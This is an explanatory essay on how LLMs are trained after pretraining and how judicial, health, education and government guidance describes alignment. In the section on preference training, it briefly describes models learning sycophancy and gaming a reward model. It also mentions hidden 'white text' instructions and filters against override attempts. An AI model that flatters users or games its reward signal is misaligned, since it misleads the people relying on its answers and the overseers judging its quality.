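# How courts, health bodies, schools and governments understand what alignment does to a model

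## How is a language model trained before the public uses it?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built on LLMs. Judges, doctors, teachers and civil servants now use these chatbots at work, and courts, health bodies, schools and governments have issued guidance on using them. This guidance may mention that a developer has fine-tuned a model, trained it for safety or reduced its bias, and many readers will have no other explanation of what those steps do. Researchers group these steps under alignment, the training and instructions intended to make a model behave as its developers want. Official texts often use the term more narrowly.

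Guidance describes alignment correctly only if it matches what developers do to a model before release, which is mostly to change numbers. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) explain the mechanism for lawyers. Text enters the network as numbers, and each layer transforms them using learned parameters called weights. A large model has billions of weights. The network then produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights. They can also leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them, which has different consequences.

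| Step | What goes in | What changes | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code | Random output becomes fluent continuation | Yes |
| Instruction fine-tuning | Requests paired with good answers | The model answers a request instead of continuing the page | Yes |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Answers that raters like become more probable | Yes |
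| Safety training | Harmful requests paired with refusals or careful replies | Refusals of such requests become more probable | Yes |
| Training on checked tasks | Problems whose answers a program can verify | Successful solutions become more probable | Yes |
| System prompt | The provider's written instructions | The text from which the model continues | No |
| Retrieved documents | Passages from a database or the web | The text from which the model continues | No |
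| Filter | The user's message or the model's reply | What gets through to the model or the user | No |

### Pretraining

Pretraining starts from random weights, so the first predictions are useless. The training program takes a stretch of real text, has the network assign probabilities to the next token, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this trillions of times. In an example from Waldon and colleagues, a good model gives "early" a high probability and "crackers" a low one after "For a long time I went to bed". The weights come to encode grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else, because these help predict the next token. The procedure doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones, so a model also scores well for predicting mistakes that are common in the training text.

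The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It also warns that outsiders know little about how companies build the most advanced models. The fullest public record of a whole training run therefore comes from a smaller project, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. Its 32-billion-weight model was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering, then on another 100 billion that included many long documents. This took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and all the later training of its first reasoning version took about nine more. At $2 per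 processor-hour, the total comes to $2.75 million, compared with the hundreds of millions that the *International AI Safety Report* gives for a leading system.

This stage produces a base model, which in principle has learned only to continue documents. But the boundary between this stage and the next has blurred. Ettinger and colleagues put some instructions and worked reasoning into the second batch of tokens to prepare the model for later training.

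### Instruction fine-tuning

To show what a base model lacks, Waldon and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the same request, "Write a haiku about the Georgetown Hoyas football team". GPT-4o, a chat model, wrote the poem, opening with "Hoyas on the field". The older davinci-002, a base model, produced "Winning contributions will receive a free pass to attend the next game". This is useless as an answer, but it is a rather good prediction of how the text would continue. On a web page, a line inviting haiku about a football team could easily belong to a competition, and the prize would come next.

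Waldon and colleagues attribute only part of the contrast to instruction tuning, because the two models differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares a more closely matched pair, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute built on top of it. He gave both models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model continued with George W. Bush, then added text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some unrelated calendar facts. Tülu 3 gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Both models produced the correct name, but post-training, which is all training after pretraining, had changed how the model responded to the prompt.

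In instruction fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers and continues next-token training on them. Lambert describes two adjustments. Errors count only on the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, is also lower. For OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, the peak rate dropped thirtyfold between pretraining and this stage. Special markers in the text separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and the model learns to end its own turn.

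InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used only about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by other language models. Examples like these are an unrepresentative sample of English, which matters when judges ask chatbots what a word ordinarily means.

### Preference training

A good example shows the model one acceptable answer, but not which of two acceptable answers people would prefer. To teach the model that, developers have it write two answers to the same request and ask a person to choose between them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many thousands of these choices into a training signal.

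Nobody can rate every answer the model will write during training, so the developer first fits a second network, the reward model, that assigns each answer a number r. The standard assumption connects those numbers to human choices like this:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

When the rewards are equal, raters split evenly. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every reward leaves the predicted choices the same. A reward therefore has no fixed zero and no meaning outside the comparisons that produced it.

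Next the developer adjusts the LLM to earn high reward. Pushed too far, this goes wrong, because the reward model is a stand-in for what people want and a model can find answers that score well and read badly. The usual remedy is a charge for moving away from the starting point. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an answer to the old model's. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the two models become more different. The developer chooses β, and a large value keeps the new model close to the old one.

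This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023):

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call the right-hand side the target, we can rearrange the quantity to maximise into a constant minus β times the divergence of the new model from the target. A divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best new model is the target itself. *FestDPO* (2026) calls the result a "reward-tilted distribution".

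Suppose someone asks whether a herbal supplement will help them sleep. The starting model says the evidence is mixed with probability 0.6 and gives a confident yes with probability 0.4. Raters prefer the confident answer, so it gets a reward of 1 and the careful answer gets 0. With β at 0.5, the careful answer has a weight of 0.6 × exp(0) = 0.6, and the confident one has a weight of 0.4 × exp(1 / 0.5), or about 2.96. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.56, raises the confident answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.83. It would be 0.64 with β at 1 and 0.97 with β at 0.25.

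The calculation used raters' approval, not the evidence on the supplement, so it would make the confident answer twice as common whether or not it was true, and training improves the model only if it is. Raters favour true answers when they can recognise errors and take the trouble to look for them. Otherwise, they may favour answers that are long, polished or confident. Where raters enjoy being agreed with, training favours answers that agree with them, and researchers call the resulting habit sycophancy.

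Real ratings show the gap even on easy questions. In HelpSteer, a public set of ratings from the chip company Nvidia, Waldon and colleagues found a request for words that rhyme with "flung". The model answered with "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung", of which only "stung" rhymes. Raters gave the reply 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness, even though Nvidia had screened them for English and had at least two people review each rating. Waldon and colleagues picked out only a few such entries and do not estimate how common they are.

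The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by some factor to get the new one, so an answer that the starting model could never produce stays at zero. If the supplement question had a third possible answer that the starting model would produce once in a million tries, and raters liked it as much as the confident one, its probability after training would be about two in a million. Preference training of this kind changes the probabilities of answers the model can already give, but does not add a new finding about sleep to the model.

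Writers disagree about how far this holds for post-training in general. Lambert calls the reweighting view the elicitation theory and compares it to a racing team that gets more speed out of a fixed chassis over a season. He thinks it fits light training, but not the heavy reinforcement learning behind the newest models. In that training, a base model trained on some maths problems learns to write out long chains of reasoning and then scores better on other kinds of reasoning test. Verma (2026) disagrees. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book based on small training runs, heads a chapter with the statement that reinforcement learning sharpens and does not expand. Both can be partly right. The formula describes the ideal result of a single round of training, but developers often run several, and repeated reweighting can make a once very rare answer common. A long answer also consists of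 many choices, and even if each is ordinary, the base model might almost never have combined them.

### Safety training

Safety training uses the same methods with different examples. The developer adds harmful requests paired with refusals or careful replies, or pairs of answers with the safer one marked as better. Safety training need not be a separate stage, and open training recipes mix safety examples with the other training data.

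Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how safety changed at each training stage of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. They gave harmful requests to each saved version and had another language model judge whether the final answer gave substantive help. Almost all of the improvement came with instruction fine-tuning, and later training reversed a little of it. On SORRY-Bench, a standard collection of harmful requests, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.0% after instruction fine-tuning. The figure rose after preference training, then fell partway back to 3.9% after the last stage. On a second collection, AILuminate, it was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after instruction fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end.

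The judge checked for substantive help, and a rambling response gives none, so the base model's figure does not mean that it refused the other 61% of requests.

Safety training changes how likely a model is to refuse. The knowledge behind a harmful answer came from pretraining, and there is good reason to think that most of it stays in the weights. Latif and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which further fine-tuning for harmless purposes weakened a model's safe behaviour. That would be hard to explain if safety training had deleted what the model knew.

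### Checked tasks and AI graders

The method of training a model on examples and then on human preferences dates from 2022, and many lay descriptions of AI still cover only those two steps. Developers have since added others. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from fairly simple instruction tuning to explicitly multi-stage systems that combine fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning and distillation. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

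The largest addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a maths problem or coding task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Verma distinguishes the main methods by what they teach: fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste as scored by a learned judge, and checked tasks teach judgment as tested by a program such as a unit test. Checked tasks reward correctness, so current models are not trained on approval alone. But this method only works for tasks with checkable answers, and a unit test cannot determine whether a letter to a bereaved parent is kind or a summary of a witness statement is fair.

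For requests like those, developers increasingly use another language model as the rater. Ettinger and colleagues did so for general chat in Olmo 3, alongside program-checked maths, code and instruction following. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that used this method throughout, with three existing chat models, around 117,000 instructions and a judge model that could mark each answer from 0 to 9. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with graders of varying price and quality. The graders that agreed most closely with the reference judges did not reliably produce the best-trained models, and low-cost graders came within 1 to 3 points of the best while cutting the estimated cost of grading by about 99%. The reference judges were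 also leading language models, so a model can go through a round of medical training in which no clinician reads its answers, although people may have written the marking criteria.

### Effects beyond the examples

A model uses one set of weights for all subjects. Training that makes it better at refusing also changes the weights it uses for code, history and small talk, so it can affect answers to questions very unlike the training examples.

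Ettinger and colleagues tested this while choosing their data. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 on a basic mixture of examples, then on the same mixture with one other type of example added. When they added safety examples, the score on a coding test fell from 23.2 to 14.0. When they added instruction-following examples instead, the coding score fell to 14.6, while the score on school-level maths problems rose from 30.1 to 42.2. The researchers give no error margins, so no single figure is very reliable, but shifts this large in subjects that the added examples did not cover are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

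The finished 7-billion-weight chat model shows the same thing between stages. Preference training raised its score from 21.8 to 43.3 on AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two chat replies. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, rose only from 67.1 to 69.1, which broadly fits the reweighting view. But its score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 65.1 to 79.6, so preference training had improved more than style. The final stage, reinforcement learning, raised the maths score again to 87.3 but lowered the score on a test of factual recall from 20.7 to 14.1. Someone who knew only that the model had been given extra training in reasoning would probably not have guessed that drop.

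A model's safety can also change without any safety training. The models that Latif and colleagues tested included versions of Olmo 3 that had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning in one area. The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 10.3% after training on following precise instructions and to 25.7% after training on coding, but rose to 55.7% after training on general requests. The training data and objectives differed between versions, so the figures cannot isolate a cause, but they are a strong reason to test a model after every round of training rather than rely on a list of what went into the training.

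### What surrounds the finished model

The public almost never uses a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model from a system: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. None of these additions changes the models' weights.

The system prompt consists of plain-language instructions that the provider places before the user's text, usually out of the user's sight. It may give the date, set a tone or, as Waldon and colleagues describe, tell the model to be helpful, balanced and inoffensive. The model processes the prompt as more text to continue from, and tends to follow the instructions because instruction fine-tuning has made that probable. A provider can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, and removing it ends its effect on new conversations.

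Retrieved documents work in much the same way. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in December 2025, defines retrieval-augmented generation as a set of techniques for including selected data in a prompt. A hospital might keep its treatment protocols in a database and use software to find the relevant page for each question and add it to the prompt. The answer can then reflect a protocol written last week. The model has not learned the protocol, and without the page it relies on what is in its weights. *AI Insights* lists both retrieval and fine-tuning as ways to connect a model to an organisation's data, and correctly describes fine-tuning as the one that refines the weights. A buyer who confuses the two could expect a fine-tuned model to quote the current protocol, or a model with retrieval to have become a specialist.

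A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or what comes out. It may block a listed word, detect an attempt to make the model ignore its instructions, or replace a reply before the user sees it. A filter doesn't change the model's own tendencies, so an answer withheld in one company's product may appear in another product that uses the same model with a different filter or none.

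A model's behaviour can change even when its weights and the question stay the same. Latif and colleagues switched the "thinking" mode of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on and off with the weights fixed. With thinking on, the unsafe rate rose at all four sizes they tried, from 31.7% to 40.8% in one case and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest model, where the difference could be noise. They also trained a small reasoning model with a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests, rewarded it for good responses, and then removed the prompt for the test. The model stayed safer than before because training had written part of the prompt's effect into the weights. A teacher or judge using a chat window cannot see such differences, and a refusal looks the same on the screen whether it came from the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

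## What do official texts say alignment is?

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales defines alignment in the glossary of its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) as any process by which AI systems "are aligned with organisational goals or ethical principles". The only example it gives is "de-biasing".

The judiciary's definition is circular, because a reader has to know what "aligned" means in order to use it. It is also so broad that "any process" includes both safety training, which changes a model's weights, and a system prompt, which doesn't. A judge therefore cannot tell whether the alignment belongs to the model or to one company's product. The definition also doesn't specify which organisation sets the goals. A reader who works in a court might think of the court service, but for a public chatbot it is mainly the developer. Finally,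 "are aligned" implies that the process worked. If a company tried to make a model fair and failed, its work would not strictly count as alignment, so a judge who hears that a model has had alignment could reasonably conclude that it now follows ethical principles.

In its January 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, the World Health Organization (WHO) explains that RLHF trains a model for how much humans will value a response. This is accurate, because preference training makes highly valued answers more common whether or not they are true. A doctor who reads WHO's description of what the training rewards can work out that people may value a soothing answer above a correct one. The English judiciary's definition does not help a judge see this, because it describes what the developer hopes to achieve.

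### The texts side by side

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2023) issued the first English guidance in December 2023, then replaced it under the same title in April 2025 and again that October (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025). US federal judges have the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, from the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency. The manual's fourth edition includes the *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Baker and Hobart (2025).

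For schools and universities, Fengchun Miao and Wayne Holmes wrote UNESCO's *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023). British civil servants have the *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) and *AI Insights*. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, issued a memorandum to US federal agencies on buying LLMs.

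| Text | Date | Who wrote it | What it contains on training after pretraining | Picture implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, first edition | December 2023 | No named drafter | Nothing | A predictor of text |
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, second edition | April 2025 | No named drafter | "Organisational goals or ethical principles"; "de-biasing" | A correction to biased data; a setting of values |
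| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, third edition | October 2025 | No named drafter | The same, plus an example of a "prompt rejection" | The same, plus a safety barrier |
| Baker and Hobart | 2025 | Two law academics | A footnote on models "later adjusted or retrained" | Continuing supervision |
| WHO on large multi-modal models | January 2024 | WHO, with an expert group | RLHF trains for how much humans will value a response | Learning what people value |
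| UNESCO on education | September 2023 | Miao and Holmes | Developers refine general models with education data | Specialist schooling |
| UK government guidance | 2025 | UK government | RLHF as human oversight; fine-tuning as refining the weights | Continuing supervision |
| OMB memorandum | December 2025 | OMB, under an executive order of July 2025 | "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" as conditions of purchase | A setting of values |

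### Texts that leave post-training out

The first English edition does not mention post-training. Baker and Hobart mention it only in the footnote. They discuss chatbots at some length without mentioning fine-tuning, human ratings, safety training or alignment.

Baker and Hobart otherwise explain in fair detail how a chatbot works. A model trains on vast amounts of text, with common parts of words represented as numbers, and an "attention" feature helps it predict which of them will best complete a phrase. They then give two reasons why ChatGPT makes mistakes, which are that it relies on statistical prediction and that it depends on its training data. A reader who accepts this account will trace every odd answer to one of these two causes. If a chatbot agrees with a litigant's bad argument, for example, the reader will probably assume that people on the internet often agree with bad arguments.

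Baker and Hobart never connect supervised learning or reinforcement learning to ChatGPT, which is surprising because their chapter explains both. They explain supervised learning with photographs of big cats that people have labelled "lion" or "tiger". Instruction fine-tuning works the same way, with good answers in place of the labels. They explain reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, with a shopping site that adjusts to whether customers take up its suggestions and with AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies that method to a chatbot's answers.

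The English glossary also describes software that learns from human judgments, but not in its entry for LLMs. Since 2023 it has included technology-assisted review, in which software helps lawyers find relevant documents in a large collection. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary explains clearly and correctly that lawyers first identify relevant documents by hand and the system then learns their criteria. The LLM entry describes training only as learning to predict the next word from enormous quantities of text, which describes only a base model. A judge could easily conclude that the document-review tool has learned from people's judgments and the chatbot has not.

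The omission has a practical effect for American judges. Baker and Hobart give them long lists of questions for anyone who offers AI evidence in court. The questions cover who trained the algorithm, on what data, who validated it, and whether the wording of the user's prompts might bias the results. "Who trained the algorithm?" could cover the people who compared a chatbot's answers and the instructions they followed, but a judge would have to know such people exist to think of asking about them. None of the questions directs a judge to the provider's system prompt.

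### From wording to mental model

A mental model is a working picture of a system that someone uses to predict what the system will do. Official bodies rarely set out to provide one, so identifying it from their wording takes some inference. One way is to ask of each sentence about training or its results what acts on what, when, and under whose control, and then to ask what a reader with no other source would expect in a situation the sentence does not cover.

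Since April 2025 the English judiciary has told judges that AI output will "inevitably reflect errors and biases in its training data", and that alignment may perhaps mitigate this. The wording suggests that bias comes from the data and that alignment can only reduce it, though the judiciary never states this. A reader would therefore expect an aligned model to be no more biased than its data, and would have no reason to look for bias that alignment introduced.

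Such readings show which interpretations a text's wording encourages, but researchers would have to ask judges or doctors to learn what they actually believe. Anyone who looks for hidden metaphors in a document will find some. The October 2025 guidance is also only seven pages long and meant for busy judges, so its writers would have left out things they know. Readers bring their own knowledge too. A judge who has spent years on software patents may fill the gaps correctly, and another may skip the glossary altogether.

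One partial safeguard is to look for passages in the same document that suggest a different reading. In the English guidance, the judiciary follows its sentence about alignment immediately by telling judges always to keep in mind the possibility of bias and the need to correct it. A judge who follows that advice will not assume that alignment has fully removed bias, whatever the previous sentence suggested.

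A systematic count across many documents would depend less on one reader's judgment. The best-known such study, *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019) by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, covered 84 documents and found some appeal to transparency in 73 of them. But Jobin and colleagues did this work three years before ChatGPT was released, and they coded the documents for ethical principles rather than accounts of training, so their count cannot show whether an institution understands RLHF.

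### Five recurring pictures

On this reading, the texts describe what happens to a model after pretraining in five different ways: as a correction applied to biased data, as specialist schooling, as a safety barrier, as the setting of values, and as continuing supervision. One text can contain several of these descriptions, and the English guidance has at least three.

The English sentence on bias most clearly presents alignment as a correction. Baker and Hobart also think that engineers can reduce bias through careful engineering, thoughtful use of data and adjusted weights, but they add that reducing one form of bias can allow others to appear. Their warning would lead a reader to test a corrected system for new faults, which the English wording gives no reason to suspect.

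Miao and Holmes give the main example of specialist training, a general model that developers refine with a smaller amount of high-quality material about education, which they call EdGPT. WHO also discusses fine-tuning for health care. Baker and Hobart similarly say that the quality of legal tools depends heavily on the data available to train them, so large firms with access to confidential files may end up with better ones. These accounts roughly liken the model to a graduate going on to medical school or a law firm. That comparison leads people to expect that expertise will grow with the amount of specialist material, and that habits from the earlier, general training will matter less.

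Evidence for the safety barrier is thinner in the court texts. In October 2025 the English judiciary added "prompt rejection" to its list of clues that a chatbot wrote a document. A careless litigant may, for example, leave in a sentence beginning "as an AI language model, I can't". The term suggests that a request is stopped before it reaches the model. On that view, a request is either blocked or receives the model's normal answer, and the model is the same in both cases. The judiciary only wanted to help judges spot AI-written text, so it would be unfair to read a theory of safety into two words, but this is the only place where the guidance mentions a refusal.

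The English definition of alignment also suggests that someone chooses a system's goals or principles and the system then has them. The April 2025 glossary reinforced this by defining "responsible AI" as the practice of designing AI with certain values, such as being trustworthy, ethical and fair. In October the judiciary dropped "ethical" from that list without explaining why. OMB's memorandum applies the same idea to purchasing by telling agencies to buy only LLMs that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. This requirement makes most sense if a vendor can set a model's outlook and a customer can specify it in a contract.

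UK government guidance presents RLHF as a form of human oversight. The name encourages that reading, because "human feedback" sounds like something that continues while a system is in use, as it would for a new employee. Baker and Hobart strengthen the impression by telling judges that a human "is always involved with an AI application", that many models keep learning as they operate, and that somebody should monitor them constantly. The English warning that public chatbots remember every question also suggests that the system is still changing. People who picture a model this way will expect someone to be watching its answers and correcting its mistakes.

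WHO's sentence on RLHF fits none of the five. It identifies the target as how much people value an answer, and leaves open whether hitting that target is good. The other descriptions all offer some assurance, such as that bias has gone down, that the model has been trained on medicine, or that safeguards are in place. That may be why WHO's sentence is the easiest to reason from when something goes wrong.

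### How alignment entered the English guidance

The word arrived in April 2025. Comparing the three editions shows how little of the original text changed around it.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of terms in the glossary | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| Entry for alignment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment as a possible remedy for bias | No | Yes | Yes |
| Example of a refusal | No | No | Yes |
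| Name given for Google's chatbot | Bard | Bard | Gemini |
| Machine learning as imitating how humans learn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbots' legal analysis as unconvincing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first edition of its AI guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary told judges that AI output would inevitably reflect the errors and biases in its training data. In the second, it added a tentative qualification to that sentence: "perhaps mitigated by any alignment strategies that may operate". It also added seven terms to the glossary, including "alignment", "hallucination" and "responsible AI".

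The judiciary gave no reason for the change. The April edition also told judges that they now had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their devices, so many readers had just become potential users, but only the date connects this to the change. The new ending made the guidance more complete, because developers do take steps against bias after pretraining and the 2023 edition did not mention them. It also made the guidance more reassuring, but it gives judges no way to find out whether an alignment strategy "operates" in the tool they are using. The two mentions of alignment also depend on each other, because a judge who reads "alignment strategies" in the section on bias and turns to the glossary will find an entry whose only example is de-biasing.

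The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's announcement of the October edition, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), described the new text as expanding on the risks of bias in training data, but the section on bias is word for word the same as in April. The October edition instead adds that a chatbot's view of the law may rest on historic as well as American law, that wrong answers "are not infrequent", and that a source the chatbot cites may be a hallucination. The one new glossary term is "white text", meaning instructions hidden in a document in a colour that people cannot see but a computer can read. The judiciary has therefore not changed its account of alignment since introducing it.

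The October text also has two cover dates, 8 October in the judiciary's own file and 31 October in the copy reproduced by EIN, an immigration law website.

### Borrowed definitions

Some of the English glossary has a commercial origin. Since 2023 the judiciary has defined machine learning as the part of AI in which a system copies human learning by means of algorithms and data, "gradually improving accuracy". In a second sentence, it adds that statistical methods train algorithms to make classifications or predictions and to uncover insights "in data mining projects". IBM's 2020 public explainer on machine learning long contained both sentences in almost the same words. The main difference is that IBM called machine learning a branch of AI and computer science, and the judiciary left out computer science. The guidance cites no source, so the drafters may have copied IBM directly or through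 someone else.

The entry for hallucination, added in April 2025, closely follows Google Cloud's public page on the subject. Google listed insufficient training data, incorrect assumptions made by the model and biases in the data as possible causes. The judiciary lists all three in nearly identical wording and adds "the model's statistical nature". This improves on Google's list, which doesn't make clear that a system that writes by choosing probable words can produce a false citation even if every document it learned from was accurate.

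Copying a definition does not make it wrong, but IBM wrote this one before chatbots were a mass product, for readers interested in sorting data and forecasting from it. A judge learns very little about ChatGPT from a description of data mining. The phrase "gradually improving accuracy" may mislead readers about chatbots, because preference training improves a model's ratings, and improves its accuracy only where more accurate answers are rated higher. The drafters kept the definition through two revisions while adding new terms around it.

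Baker and Hobart also draw on IBM, but they do so openly. Their footnotes cite nine of the company's explainers, on subjects from neural networks to superintelligence. They adapt an example from IBM's website about a surfer who weighs the waves, the weather and recent shark sightings before deciding whether to go out. Their six stages of building a machine learning system come from a textbook by Kush Varshney, an IBM Fellow. But they reject the comparison with human learning that the English judges kept. They write that AI "is not 'learning' as humans do", because it uses mathematical models to get better at a task.

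The sources help to explain why post-training is missing. Varshney's stages run from specifying a problem, through collecting and preparing data, to modelling, evaluation and deployment. They suit a system built for one purpose, such as spotting tumours or ranking loan applications, whose developer knows the right answers and trains the model on them. A chatbot's developer first trains a general predictor, then teaches it how to respond. Fine-tuning and preference training have no obvious place in a sequence that treats training as a single stage. However, Baker and Hobart quote a passage on programmers who "tweak the model" over time to make it more accurate.

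### Who wrote the guidance, and how often it changes

No edition of the English guidance names a drafter or a technical adviser. Air and McWhirter (2024), in *Judiciary publishes guidance for judicial office holders on the use of AI*, a note for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, report that the first edition was produced in consultation with three of the most senior judges (the Lady Chief Justice, the Senior President of Tribunals and the Master of the Rolls) and the Deputy Head of Civil Justice. Holders of the first three offices put their names to the October 2025 announcement, together with Lord Justice Birss, the Lead Judge for Artificial Intelligence. These sources don't show who chose the definition of alignment, or whether anyone who trains models saw it before publication.

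The American chapter has named authors who describe their own backgrounds. James Baker directs an institute for security policy and law at Syracuse University and sits on the Data Protection Review Court, and Laurie Hobart teaches law at the same university. They thank Matthew Mittelsteadt, their co-author on an earlier guide for federal judges, and three anonymous National Academies reviewers for helping develop the ideas. The chapter therefore had more outside review than the English guidance is known to have had, but it still doesn't cover post-training.

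Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, reports in its note *Guidance issued for judicial office holders on the use of AI* that the English judiciary launched its guidance as the "first step" in a planned series of work and promised to keep it under review as the technology developed. The first revision came 16 months later, in April 2025. It still named Bard as a chatbot in which judges could turn off their chat history, although Google had renamed Bard in February 2024. The October 2025 edition corrected the name. The judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of 9 October 2026 still gave October 2025 as the date of the guidance's latest update.

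The guidance's outdated claim about what chatbots can do matters more than an old product name. In all three editions, the judiciary advises against using chatbots for legal analysis because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This was already doubtful in December 2023. Baker and Hobart report that GPT-4, released that March, answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions on a US bar exam correctly and scored about 4.2 out of 6 on the essays. In the same edition, the judiciary also warned that AI-written submissions may look highly persuasive until a closer reading turns up obvious errors. Judges who expect a chatbot's reasoning to sound weak are more likely to miss those errors.

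By October 2025 developers had also changed how they trained models, using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to teach them to write long chains of reasoning. Hardly any public chatbot did this in 2023. The judiciary kept the sentence, including the word "current", which now refers to models that did not exist when the drafters first used it. The sentence is wrong about chatbots in late 2026. The advice attached to it may still be sound, since a model that argues well can base its argument on a case it made up.

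The position statement has a different tone. Birss issued it as lead judge for AI, according to Scottish Legal News's *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. In it, the judiciary describes AI as having "potentially transformative implications for justice" and calls its own approach "cautious but positive". It also presents the statement as a complement to the guidance. In October 2026, the statement linked to that guidance, which described chatbots as unable to reason convincingly.

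Baker and Hobart expected their chapter to become outdated, and wrote that the field would change before it reached print. The chapter mixes older and newer material. They describe ChatGPT's versions as of 2024, then report the release of GPT-5 in summer 2025. They took their glossary from the earlier guide, which the Federal Judicial Center published in 2023, and it classes all AI now in use as "narrow", meaning good at one task or a few. But in the chapter they suggest that today's systems may lie somewhere between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence, which could move from task to task as a person does. Their account of chatbots leaves out post-training. The previous edition of the *Reference Manual* came out in 2011, and if the next one takes as long, American judges will be using this account until nearly 2040.

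## Does alignment remove the bias a model learned from its data?

Researchers have tested three predictions that follow from the view that alignment can only reduce the bias a model learned from its data, and none holds reliably. The wording of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary suggests this view. If it were right, alignment would never make a model more biased. Successful training would reduce the bias itself as well as the remarks that reveal it, and a model that improved on one test of bias would improve on others, because it would have less bias left.

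The UK Government's *AI Playbook* (2025), written for civil servants, traces bias to training data, but also to the people who design and deploy a system, the wording of prompts, and users who follow only some of a system's recommendations. It tells departments to measure decisions for different groups of people, including people who belong to several groups at once. The UK Government's *AI Playbook principles*, a set of office posters, leaves out most of this and tells staff to "test tools to minimise bias in their data at all stages". Testing can reveal bias in a tool's answers, but it can't change the training data, which a department that buys a chatbot rarely sees.

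Doctors who read WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) also learn mostly about problems in the data. WHO notes that most health data come from rich countries, that genetic data come disproportionately from people of European descent, and that electronic health records are full of errors. A model asked to summarise treatment for a health ministry in a poor country might therefore describe care that only a rich country could provide. Under the same heading, WHO quotes OpenAI's admission that "GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch" both produced biased content. OpenAI had tuned the early version only to follow instructions, but had also given the launch version safety training. The quotation therefore shows that bias remained after safety training, but doctors are unlikely to notice this because WHO doesn't explain the two names.

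### Running one case twice

Researchers look for this kind of bias with a matched-pair test. They give a model the same case twice and change only one detail, such as a name, a dialect or a patient's social group. If the answers differ consistently, the changed detail must be the reason. Sociolinguists used a similar test in the 1960s, when they played people recordings in two languages or dialects and asked what the speakers were like. Economists later sent employers job applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

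In an invented example, a school wants a chatbot to suggest which pupils should join an advanced maths class. A tester writes 1,000 pupil files and makes two copies of each, one with a name common in group A and one with a name common in group B. The tester also asks the chatbot 1,000 direct questions about the two groups. The developer then trains the model against bias, and the tester repeats both tests.

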